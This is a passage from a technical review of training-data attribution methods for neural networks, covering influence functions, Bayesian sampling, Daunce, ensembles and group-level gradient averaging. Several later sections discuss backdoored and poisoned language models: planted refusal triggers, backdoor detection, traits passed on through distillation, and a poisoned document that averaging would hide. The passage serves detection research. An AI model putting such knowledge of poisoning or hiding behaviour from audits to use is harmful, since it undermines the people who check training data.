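With few samples, smoothing can make the gradient worse, because the term H_i δ averages to zero only over many samples. In the ReLU network the curvature along u is 100, so noise of 0.05 changes the gradient by about 5, and an average of ten draws is still off by about 1.6. Away from the kink, where the true gradient is −5, smoothing adds this error without any benefit. Using each δ together with −δ would remove the error.

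### From gradients to losses that move together

An influence score multiplies two gradients, and averaging the product differs from multiplying the averages. For quadratic losses,

average of g_q(θ + δ)·g_i(θ + δ) = g_q·g_i + σ² tr(H_i H_q)

The trace tr(H_i H_q) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two Hessians. It is large when the two losses curve in the same directions.

In the linear model from the start, example i has input (1, 2), the query has input (2, 1), and their gradients at θ = (1, 0) have a dot product of 16. The trace is also 16, so with σ = 0.5 the average is 16 + 0.5² × 16 = 20. If the query's target changes from 4 to 0, its gradient changes sign and the dot product becomes −16, but the Hessians and trace stay the same. The average is then −12. With σ above 1, the average becomes positive, so an example that harms the query appears to help it. The Gauss–Newton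 parts of the two Hessians can never make the trace negative, so the extra term mostly reflects how closely two examples are related, regardless of whether one helps or harms the other.

A similar calculation gives a way to avoid gradients altogether. Add the same noise to the parameters many times, record the losses on i and q each time, and compute their covariance, which is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. For quadratic losses,

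covariance of L_i and L_q = σ² g_i·g_q + ½ σ⁴ tr(H_i H_q)

With small noise, the covariance is the dot product of the gradients times σ². The trace term starts to matter at smaller σ when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. If g_i·g_q is 0.02 and the trace is 100, the two terms are equal at σ = 0.02.

Estimating the covariance takes many forward passes, which compute the loss without differentiating it. When the linear terms dominate, the correlation between the two losses equals the cosine between the two gradients. An estimate of a small correlation from K independent draws has a standard error of about 1/√K, so distinguishing a cosine of 0.02 from zero requires well over 2,500 draws.

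### The Bayesian influence function

Equal noise in every direction is a poor model of how training data constrain a network. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use noise that adapts to the loss. They sample parameters with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(θ) − (γ/2) |θ − θ*|²)

where L is the average training loss, θ* is the trained model, nβ sets how strongly the data constrain the samples, and γ keeps them close to θ*. Settings with a high training loss are unlikely, so the samples vary little in steep directions and more in flat ones.

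For a distribution of this kind, a standard result from statistical physics states that giving example i a little extra weight changes the average loss on the query by minus the covariance of the two losses. A positive covariance means that the example helps. The calculation works as follows:

1. Start at the trained model.
2. Compute the loss on every training example and every query, and record it.
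3. Take a step of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is a mini-batch gradient step plus a pull back towards θ* and some random noise.
4. Repeat the last two operations, usually in several independent chains.
5. Compute the covariance of each training example's recorded losses with each query's.

For a step size ε, the update is

θ ← θ − (ε/2) [nβ ĝ(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √ε z

where ĝ is the average gradient of the mini-batch and z is standard Gaussian noise.

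If the trained model is at a minimum and the loss is nearly quadratic, the samples have covariance (nβH + γI)⁻¹. The score is then g_q·(nβH + γI)⁻¹g_i plus a term involving the two Hessians. The first term is a damped influence function, with damping γ/(nβ) relative to H. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, γ was 10,000 and nβ was 200, so the damping was 50. Under this approximation, only directions with a curvature of around 50 or more get much less weight than in a plain dot product.

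The Hessian term can detect effects that the influence function misses. In the plane example, the influence function predicts that the ambiguous photo has no effect. Suppose the other photos hold θ₁ + θ₂ at 1, the ambiguous photo has weight 1, and γ is 1. The samples lie on the line (0.5 + s, 0.5 − s), where s has a variance of 1/3. Removing the photo raises that variance to 1/2. The query's average score stays at 0.5, but individual scores vary more, so the average squared error grows and the covariance is positive. This matches the photo's effect over many runs, which is to reduce the spread of scores without changing their mean. The covariance doesn't show whether the photo raised or lowered the query's score in a particular run.

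#### Accuracy and cost

Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian method on a ResNet-9 with 2 million parameters, using four chains of 100 draws. Its LDS was close to that of EK-FAC, a widely used approximation to the influence function: slightly better when the pool of training examples was small and slightly worse when it was large. Both methods consistently beat plain gradient similarity and single-model TRAK.

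Kreer and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds. The Bayesian method, EK-FAC and gradient similarity had similar LDS values within each seed, but those values varied substantially between seeds. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. In either case, smoothing around a single model cannot remove this variation between seeds.

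The results for language models were weaker. For Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the LDS was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The 0.110 was the best value from a wide search over settings, and the score was sensitive to them. On CIFAR-10, the LDS stayed stable across settings as long as the sampled losses had settled down. Kreer and colleagues attribute the language result to immature sampling practice and expect the gap to close. They also acknowledge that nβ and γ are part of the definition of the score, so people who use different settings measure somewhat different things.

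The computation required depends on the number of examples. On the ResNet, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method. On the largest Pythia models, which have billions of parameters, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster, because EK-FAC first has to fit its approximation of the Hessian. But the Pythia comparison covered only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. The Bayesian method used 2,000 draws, each with a forward pass over every example. Doing the same for a whole training set would take about as much computation as several hundred epochs of training, if a training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

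The scores also differ in sign. For a photo of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC rated them as harmful. The Bayesian method's most negative scores were about a tenth the size of its most positive ones. Kreer and colleagues suggest that their settings capture coarse similarities, such as both images showing fruit, and blur finer distinctions. The Hessian term may also contribute, since it is rarely negative.

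Because the method does not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, it also works partway through training. Lee and colleagues used it this way to track how influence changes between stages. If the model has not yet trained on an example at an early checkpoint, the score is still well defined, but it measures how sensitive the model would be to adding the example, not how the example has already affected it.

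### Daunce

Another way to generate nearby models is to keep training the model on randomly altered data. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, start from a trained model θ₀ and make K altered copies. For each copy, they draw a random subset of the training data, give every example in it a random number ξ between 0 and 1, and minimise the average of

L_i(θ) − L_i(θ₀) − 2ξ_i g_i(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

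If 2ξ were always 1, the last term would cancel each example's gradient at θ₀ and the parameters would stay there. Because 2ξ varies between 0 and 2, each example moves them slightly in one direction or the other. The influence score is the covariance or correlation of two examples' losses across the K copies.

The random pushes move the parameters by about

H⁻¹ · average of (2ξ_i − 1) g_i

so the copies vary less in directions where the loss is steep. Pan and colleagues show that the expected covariance is proportional to g_q·H⁻¹g_i, the influence function. Their derivation replaces the average of g_i g_iᵀ by the Hessian. The two are equal for a model whose probabilities are correct, but a network that has overfitted or is still improving may be some way from that. The derivation also leaves out the random subsets.

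The Daunce experiment on CIFAR-10 used 200 copies of a ResNet-9, each trained for one epoch on 30 per cent of the data. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.124 with covariance and 0.130 with correlation. Correlation divides out the size of each example's fluctuations, so a few examples with very large gradients cannot dominate the ranking. Daunce clearly beat TRAK and was comparable to EK-FAC. But the comparison put TRAK at a disadvantage by using a single model, since TRAK normally averages over several.

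Adding copies beyond about 30 helps little. The curve that Pan and colleagues fitted to the LDS levels off at only about 0.16, and it reaches 57 per cent of that ceiling with 10 copies and 92 per cent with 30. More copies reduce the error of the estimate, but the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 must come from something else, such as the influence function's own assumptions or the noise in retraining.

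Pan and colleagues also applied Daunce to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. They used 100 copies with LoRA adapters and trained each for 30 steps. Together the copies processed about 192,000 examples, or nearly ten passes through the data, not counting the forward passes needed to record the losses. To check the scores, they removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned again and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. In mathematics, removing the examples chosen by Daunce consistently made more answers wrong than removing those chosen by LoGra, an influence function that works with compressed gradients. In instruction following, the methods differed clearly only after more than 5,000 examples, a quarter of the data, were removed. These results support the ranking of large groups but provide little evidence about any single example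 in them.

Since Daunce needs only losses, it can work without access to a model's weights. Pan and colleagues dropped the gradient term and made 50 copies of several GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In 500 of the 5,000 training examples, they had planted a trigger word that caused refusals. For the triggered refusals they show, the top-ranked examples include planted ones, though these are a handful of cases, not a measured success rate.

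### How much correlated samples help

All these methods draw samples that have something in common, which limits how much averaging can achieve. Suppose each of m samples gives a score whose error has variance V, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance

V [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

| Correlation between errors | Variance left with 10 samples | With 100 samples | With unlimited samples |
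|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90% | 90% |

Averaging ten independent samples reduces the variance to 10 per cent of a single sample's. If every pair of samples has a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten only reduces it to 55 per cent, and averaging a hundred to about 50 per cent. Noisy copies of one model share that model's peculiarities, so their errors may be strongly correlated. Separately trained models share much less, but each one requires a full training run.

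### Averaging over separately trained models

Gradients from separately trained models cannot be averaged entry by entry. The same parameter can play a different role in each network, because the hidden units may be in a different order. Each model's gradients must first be turned into dot products or scores, which do not depend on the order of the units.

TRAK uses this kind of average. It trains each model on a different random half of the data and compresses the gradients of the model's output by random projection. Its score is the product of two factors, each averaged over the models first. The first factor is the training example's error, which is one minus the probability the model gives to the right class. The second is the similarity between the output gradients of the training example and the test example, corrected for how the rest of the data constrain the model. Park and colleagues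 report that on CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK can match datamodels, which fit scores directly to the results of thousands of retrainings, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, asked whether the models being averaged have to be trained independently. They tried two ways of producing different models with less computation. A dropout ensemble takes one trained network and, for each member of the ensemble, switches off a new random tenth of the units in certain layers. A LoRA ensemble trains one base model and then fine-tunes several small adapters, each on a random half of the data.

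On MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, TRAK had a higher LDS with five networks that used dropout than with 25 that didn't. For a model trained on piano music, one network with dropout beat ten without. One base model with three LoRA adapters matched five separate models, with 78 per cent less training time, 61 per cent less time to compute scores and 80 per cent less storage.

Dropout cannot reproduce the differences between separately trained networks, so part of the benefit of an ensemble must come from smoothing around each model. Deng, Zhang and colleagues got a similar LDS when they used dropout only for the error factor and took the gradients from the original networks, which also roughly halved the time to compute the scores. A well-fitted example has an error close to zero, which may be a poor measure of how much the example mattered during training. Dropout restores some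 of that error. The improvement may therefore come more from steadier errors than from steadier gradients, although the experiment was not designed to separate them.

Averaging with dropout also improved the influence function and plain gradient similarity on MNIST, but neither method had meaningful accuracy on the harder tasks, so Deng, Zhang and colleagues did not test them there.

Park and colleagues suggested averaging over checkpoints from a single run, which saves training time. But checkpoints differ systematically as well as randomly. If an example's gradient is −5 at one checkpoint and 1 at another because the model has since fitted the example, the average of −2 describes neither checkpoint. Summing such values is right for TracIn, because each checkpoint represents a different stretch of training. But in a score meant to describe the finished model, early checkpoints introduce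 an error that averaging in more of them will not remove.

### What early gradient lengths show

Averaging over runs can make a useless measurement useful. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) tried to identify early in training which images were unnecessary. They scored each image by the length of its gradient, averaged over separately initialised runs. They reasoned that removing an example from one step changes the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the removed gradient, so an example with a short gradient can have little immediate effect on the loss on other examples.

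Gradient lengths measured early in training identified the images to remove when averaged over ten runs, but not when taken from a single run. A simpler score worked even better: the length of the error vector, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Averages of this score, taken after a few epochs, made it possible to discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 with a loss of about 1 per cent.

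Scores from one run had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the average of ten. If all the runs are equally noisy, that implies a correlation of about 0.51 between two single runs and about 0.96 between a ten-run average and an average over unlimited runs. This fits their advice that 10 to 20 runs are enough. The shared part of the scores is what they wanted to measure, so correlation between runs is desirable here, unlike correlation between errors.

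Paul and colleagues computed these correlations for gradient lengths before any training, and a software bug had corrupted results of that kind in the original paper. They describe similar behaviour for error lengths at epoch 10, which the correction does not cover.

*Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) revealed the bug. Kirsch could not reproduce the original paper's result that averaged gradient lengths were informative even before training. Choosing images by their averaged score before training worked no better than choosing them at random, and the score closely followed the length of the input, which depends only on the pixel values. Gradient lengths from later in training were useful, and Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

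Averaging over random networks had thus ranked the images consistently, but by a property that did not matter. An average converges on whatever the runs have in common, and only an outside test, such as retraining on the selected images, can show whether what they share matters.

The averaged scores also measure the strength of an image's effect on the network but not its direction, so they don't show which queries the image helps or harms. They can guide the choice of training data but cannot trace a particular behaviour to individual images.

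Images with larger errors also tend to have less stable gradients. Paul and colleagues measured how much the tangent kernel changed from one epoch to the next for groups of 100 images, and found that it changed faster for images with larger errors. When they gave a tenth of the images random labels, the kernel changed more slowly for the images with the very largest errors, perhaps because the network was making no progress on them.

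### Whether an average still explains one model

An investigator with one deployed model can object that an average over other models doesn't describe the deployed one. In the plane example, the effect averages to zero across the two runs, although it is nonzero in each.

This matters more when an example's effects vary more between runs. If the effects in two runs correlate at ρ, a perfect average over runs correlates at √ρ with the effects in any single run and accounts for a share ρ of their variance. In the MNIST experiment by K and Søgaard, the correlation was about 0.04, so even a perfect average would correlate at only 0.2 with the effects in the run under investigation and account for 4 per cent of their variance. For the arithmetic models in *MathaMAGICal*, scores for the same blocks of text correlated at no more than 0.08 between seeds, so the limits are 0.28 and 8 per cent.

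On this evidence, the objection is right about single examples but is weaker where runs agree. Paul and colleagues found that error lengths from a ResNet-18 worked as well for choosing a VGG network's training images as the VGG network's own scores. A ranking that transfers like this must reflect the data more than any one network, so it is unsuitable for explaining why two networks trained on the same images behave differently.

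The objection applies only if the goal is to explain a single model. For Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the target is the distribution over runs, so an average over runs estimates the right quantity. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* argues more generally that researchers should decide what they want to estimate before they choose an approximation.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to averages over nearby parameters, because every sample stays close to the model being studied. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use this kind of averaging in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Like Kreer and colleagues, they sample parameters around one trained model. They then measure how closely the loss on a suspicious input correlates with the losses on a small set of trusted inputs, using the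 model's own answer as the label for the suspicious input. A low correlation suggests that the model is handling the input unusually.

The test separated triggered inputs from normal ones in language models with a score of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain this by arguing that a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact has to use directions in which the loss on normal inputs is flat, so its gradients have little in common with those of normal inputs. They prefer correlation to covariance because losses on abnormal inputs fluctuate more, which can inflate the covariance.

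The backdoor test is good evidence that sampling around a model reveals something specific to that model. But the test uses no training data, and it shows which inputs the finished model handles similarly, not which training examples caused it to do so. Averaging over nearby parameters can give a steadier estimate of how sensitive the finished model is to its training examples, but it may miss effects that were determined early in training.

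## Averaging over groups of examples

Researchers can keep the model fixed and average over many examples, which gives a score for a group, such as all the arithmetic problems in a dataset. Averaging over nearby parameters or separately trained models, by contrast, still gives a score for one example. Group scores are usually much steadier, but they leave out whatever is peculiar to a single example.

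### A shared direction plus individual noise

Scale every gradient in a group to length 1. A simple model, which Kim and colleagues use to correct their measurements, splits each gradient into a direction that the whole group shares and a part of its own:

g_i = √c μ + √(1 − c) η_i

The shared direction μ and the individual parts η_i all have length 1, and the η_i are independent and average to zero. In a space with millions of dimensions, independent random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between two gradients from the group is about c. At c = 0.05, the shared part makes up only 5 per cent of each gradient's squared length.

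Averaging n gradients leaves the shared part as it is, while the individual parts partly cancel, and their squared length falls from 1 − c to (1 − c)/n. The cosine between the average and μ is therefore

match = √c / √(c + (1 − c)/n)

| Cosine between two members (c) | 1 example | 10 examples | 64 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
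| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With c = 0.05, a single gradient is 77 degrees from the shared direction, and averaging 64 gradients reduces the angle to just under 29 degrees. For the average to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the shared direction, it must include about 80 examples at c = 0.05 and about 420 at c = 0.01.

The formula assumes that the individual parts of the gradients are independent, so ten copies of one document count as one example. If the two halves of a group have gradients in unrelated directions, the group's average lies midway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, and describes neither half well.

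### Changes that the whole group shares

Between two checkpoints, the shared direction can turn and the individual parts can change. Averaging over the group removes only the individual changes.

In the earlier example of 100 gradients, the average kept a stable direction because the shared part, μ, stayed fixed. If μ instead turns by 60 degrees between the checkpoints, averaging over more examples cannot raise the cosine between the old and new averages above 0.5.

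Examples in a group do change together in real networks. The losses on images of planes against blue sky, for instance, rose and fell together at the edge of stability. In the network that learned about living things, the average effect of many dog examples on the sparrow would still have been helpful at first and harmful later, because the reversal came from the stage of learning and not from anything specific to one dog.

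The correlations from the SVRG experiments leave out the part of the gradient that examples share, so they are a poor guide to how long a group's average gradient stays accurate.

### Why shared directions do most of the learning

The idea that learning depends mainly on shared directions goes back to Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, who wanted to explain why networks that can memorise random labels still find general patterns in real data. The argument starts with two examples, a and b. The network can improve on each in two equally good ways, one that helps both examples and one that helps only that example. The sum of their gradients is

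g_a + g_b = (part peculiar to a) + 2 × (common part) + (part peculiar to b)

A training step therefore moves the parameters twice as far in the common direction as in either of the others.

The advantage grows with the number of examples. In the model above, when n gradients are added, the shared part of the sum has squared length n²c and the individual part has squared length n(1 − c). To first order, the fall in the total loss is proportional to the squared length of the whole sum. For 100 examples with c = 0.05, the shared part accounts for 84 per cent of that fall, although it makes up only 5 per cent of each gradient's squared length.

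Chatterjee tested the idea by training a network with one hidden layer on MNIST after shuffling the labels of some of the images. Shuffling makes the examples less alike, so their gradients should agree less and training should be slower. Training was slower, as predicted, and the network learned correctly labelled images faster than mislabelled ones. These results fit the hypothesis but could have other explanations. A direct comparison of how much the two kinds of image contributed in the first ten steps gave only modest statistical support.

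In the same experiment, the network eventually fitted every label, including the shuffled ones. When a quarter or half of the labels were shuffled, the mislabelled images accounted for most of the fall in loss after the network had fitted the others. Shared directions dominated early in training, but the network still needed individual directions to memorise the exceptions.

Chatterjee also points out that training changes which examples count as similar. A group with a strong shared direction at one checkpoint may have a weak one at another, so c depends on the parameters.

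### Scoring regions of a pre-training corpus

Group averages make it possible to ask which parts of a pre-training corpus support a given ability. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, did this for OLMo3-7B, an open language model whose training data are public, because they considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. They proceeded as follows:

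1. Sort 1.1 billion web pages and PDFs by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins, such as question-and-answer forums about social life.
2. Draw up to 10,000 documents from each bin, or 5.68 million in all.
3. Use TrackStar to score every document against every question in four multiple-choice benchmarks.
4. Average the scores over all the documents in a bin and all the questions in a benchmark.

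TrackStar's score is a dot product of normalised gradients, so the last step gives the same number as the dot product of the bin's and the benchmark's average gradients. Averaging over 10,000 documents makes even a weak shared direction easy to detect. If pairs of documents in a bin had an average cosine of only 0.001, the bin's average gradient would still have a cosine of 0.95 with the shared direction.

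Across the 576 bins, scores on SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with scores on the other three benchmarks, which cover science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Those three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other.

The bin of customer-support pages about literature scored 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA and below the mean for the other three benchmarks. It accounts for about 44 per cent of the variance in SocialIQA's scores. If the reported correlations are Pearson correlations, leaving the bin out would raise the three low ones to about 0.35 to 0.37. The difference between the benchmarks would be smaller but still large.

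The corpus contains only about 34,000 documents of this kind. Matlin and colleagues sampled the bins equally to compare small regions with large ones, and a bin's score is an average per document. A bin this small can therefore rank first even if it contributed very little to the model.

Averaging also does not correct for computing the gradients after the model has trained on the documents. The documents' gradients come from the finished base model, and the questions' gradients come from a later version trained to follow instructions. If the gradients of all the documents in a bin shared a different direction when the model trained on them, the bin's score does not reflect that direction, however many documents the average includes.

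#### Checking the scores by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues tested the scores using unlearning, which is further training designed to make a model forget selected documents. Within each topic, they compared forgetting the documents that scored highest for a benchmark with forgetting random documents. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the project's summary, reports the results in the table, which gives the extra loss of accuracy from forgetting the high-scoring documents, over 24 topics and three seeds.

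| Benchmark | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science knowledge (MMLU STEM) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge (MMLU) | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect is clear for SocialIQA and doubtful for the two knowledge benchmarks. Forgetting the high-scoring documents hurt science reasoning slightly less than forgetting random ones did.

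This comparison keeps the topic fixed and chooses documents by their own scores, so it tests whether these scores can be used to select useful sets of documents within a topic, not whether the bin averages rank the bins correctly. It suggests that noisy document scores can be informative when many are used together, at least for SocialIQA. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not identify individual documents as causes.

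### Letting the gradients define the groups

Topics and formats are categories that people chose, and a network may group its training data differently. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, finds the groups from the gradients themselves. Rosser argues that scoring single documents captures only part of what training teaches, because a model learns arithmetic from many examples that push its weights in a common direction, not from any one of them. The method looks for those directions:

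1. Compute the gradient of every training document at the fine-tuned model.
2. Compress the gradients and rescale them by curvature, so that a few steep directions do not dominate.
3. Find a set of directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few atoms approximates each document's gradient.
4. Take the 20 documents that use an atom most, and compute the average cosine between their original gradients. Rosser calls this the atom's coherence.

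Coherence is an estimate of c for those 20 documents. It tends to be higher than for a typical group because the method selects documents that have something in common.

Rosser applied this to Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 instructions and answers, and extracted 500 atoms. Five had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 had one above 0.1. The most coherent atoms corresponded to short factual answers (0.73), grammar correction (0.67), yes/no classification (0.65) and simple arithmetic (0.64). Rosser considers most of the other 457 to be noise or overly broad mixtures. Low coherence alone does not show this, because an atom typically involved about 100 documents, and the average of 100 gradients with c = 0.05 has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with their shared direction.

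Rosser also changed the model's weights along five of the atoms. Moving them one way along the atom for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bullets from 33 to 94 per cent, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. That atom had a coherence of only 0.10. The yes/no atom had a coherence of 0.65, but moving along it raised the corresponding behaviour by just 12 points. An atom can therefore have a large effect on behaviour even when the gradients behind it barely agree.

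Steering shows that a direction controls a behaviour in the finished model, but not that the documents behind the atom taught the model that behaviour. Establishing that would require training without those documents. All the gradients also come from one checkpoint, so the method cannot detect a direction that many documents shared early in fine-tuning but not at the end.

### Traits spread across a dataset

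Some traits may be too faint in any single document for a per-document score to detect. Suppose the direction that produces an unwanted habit makes up a thousandth of each gradient's squared length. A single gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.03 with that direction, while the average of 5,000 gradients has a similarity of 0.91. This calculation assumes that the documents share nothing else. Real documents also share a language, a layout and a style, which an investigator has to separate from the habit.

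Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers, can pass on traits of this kind. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda point out in *GhostBusters* that a student can inherit a teacher's unwanted trait even after developers remove the documents that obviously display it. One possible reason, considered in *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, is that the model infers from the data as a whole what sort of assistant would have produced it, and any such assistant also has the trait.

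In November 2026, Rosser and colleagues introduced GradDiff, an unsupervised method for identifying such traits without knowing in advance which one to look for. They tested it on Phantom Transfer, a testbed with poisoned and clean datasets of teacher responses, and report that it can identify the poisoned trait. The result is encouraging for auditing whole datasets, although the trait was deliberately planted in a controlled setting. Identifying a trait is also different from tracing it to a single document, which may be impossible if thousands of documents each carry a little of it.

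### When the shared direction is the answer format

As with averages over runs, the examples in a group may share something other than what the investigator cares about. Kim and colleagues tested whether the gradients of fine-tuning examples reflect the task or only the form of the answer. Task and answer form usually go together. For example, tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple choice.

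To separate them, they rewrote five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats each, giving 35 datasets. The formats were of three kinds: true/false or yes/no, a choice of four options, and JSON, a structured text format. They computed the gradients of 64 examples from each dataset and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two different datasets.

These averages are hard to compare directly, because some datasets have noisier gradients than others. If datasets A and B follow the shared-direction model with cosines c_A and c_B, then

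average cosine between A and B = cos(μ_A, μ_B) × √(c_A c_B)

Each gradient contains only a fraction √c of its dataset's shared direction, so noise in both datasets' gradients shrinks the average cosine between them. Kim and colleagues measure c_A and c_B within each dataset and divide the average by √(c_A c_B), a correction that dates to Charles Spearman's 1904 work. For example, if c_A is 0.05, c_B is 0.2 and the measured average is 0.04, the corrected cosine is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4.

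The corrected cosine was near 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same class of answer format, and near zero between datasets with the same task but different format classes. For example, maths problems with options A to D had a higher cosine with science questions with options 1 to 4 than with the same maths problems in true/false form. Pairs of datasets that shared neither task nor format class averaged −0.001, so the method reliably gives a value near zero for unrelated datasets.

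Kim and colleagues found that format dominated the averaged gradients in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at every stage of training they examined, from an early pre-training checkpoint onwards. Each measurement compares gradients within one checkpoint, so the format direction may have changed between checkpoints. But an investigator relying on the averages would have concluded at every stage that two datasets were related, and would have been wrong about the task.

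Averaging makes this problem worse. Suppose two datasets each have c = 0.05, and the cosine between their shared directions is 0.4, entirely because of their format. The average cosine between single examples from the two datasets is then only 0.02, which is easy to dismiss, but the cosine between the averages of 64 examples from each is 0.31.

The same bias appears in the training data that LESS selects. Kim and colleagues analysed the selections that its developers had released for three target benchmarks. Multiple-choice answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for a multiple-choice target as in the whole pool, although this was a rise from only 0.9 per cent to just over 3 per cent. For the other two targets, answers in the target's format were 2.4 and 1.9 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Kim and colleagues accept that examples in the right format often improve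 benchmark scores, but they object to reading the selections as evidence of shared skills.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond short answers. The gradients cover only the answer, which is often a single letter or word and so has little content, whereas pre-training documents are much longer. All four benchmarks in the OLMo3 study are multiple choice, so answer format alone cannot explain why SocialIQA differed from the other three, but style might. According to the project's summary, pages in SocialIQA's top bin average 245 words and contain a lot of dialogue and many first- and second-person pronouns. They could therefore resemble questions about everyday situations whether or not they help a model learn social reasoning.

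The objection applies more strongly to Gradient Atoms. Rosser interprets the atoms as strategies for different tasks, but yes/no classification and short factual answers are formats as much as tasks. The steering tests detected behaviours by their surface form, such as lines that begin with a bullet. Rewriting the same instructions in several formats, as Kim and colleagues did, would show whether the atoms follow the task or the format.

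### One document in a large group

Averaging can hide an important member of a group even when the group's shared direction is right. Suppose a bin holds 10,000 documents whose scores average zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, except for one poisoned document with a score of 0.5. That document raises the bin's average by 0.00005, half the average's standard error. The OLMo3 study sampled fewer than one in 200 of the corpus's unique documents, so it would probably have missed the poisoned one.

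A group of examples can matter even when its average is near zero. The arithmetic models needed worked examples to learn their new skill, but those examples were almost as common among the most harmful blocks of text as among the most helpful. A group's effect can also depend on what else is in the training set. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples that did little on their own had a large effect when mixed with clean ones.

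Memorised examples are the hardest case for group scores. If a model has memorised a phone number that appears in one document, the relevant part of the gradient is unique to that document, and averaging removes it along with the noise. An investigator can isolate that part by subtracting the group's average from the document's gradient, but this restores all the individual variation that averaging had removed, including any change in the gradient since the model trained on the document.
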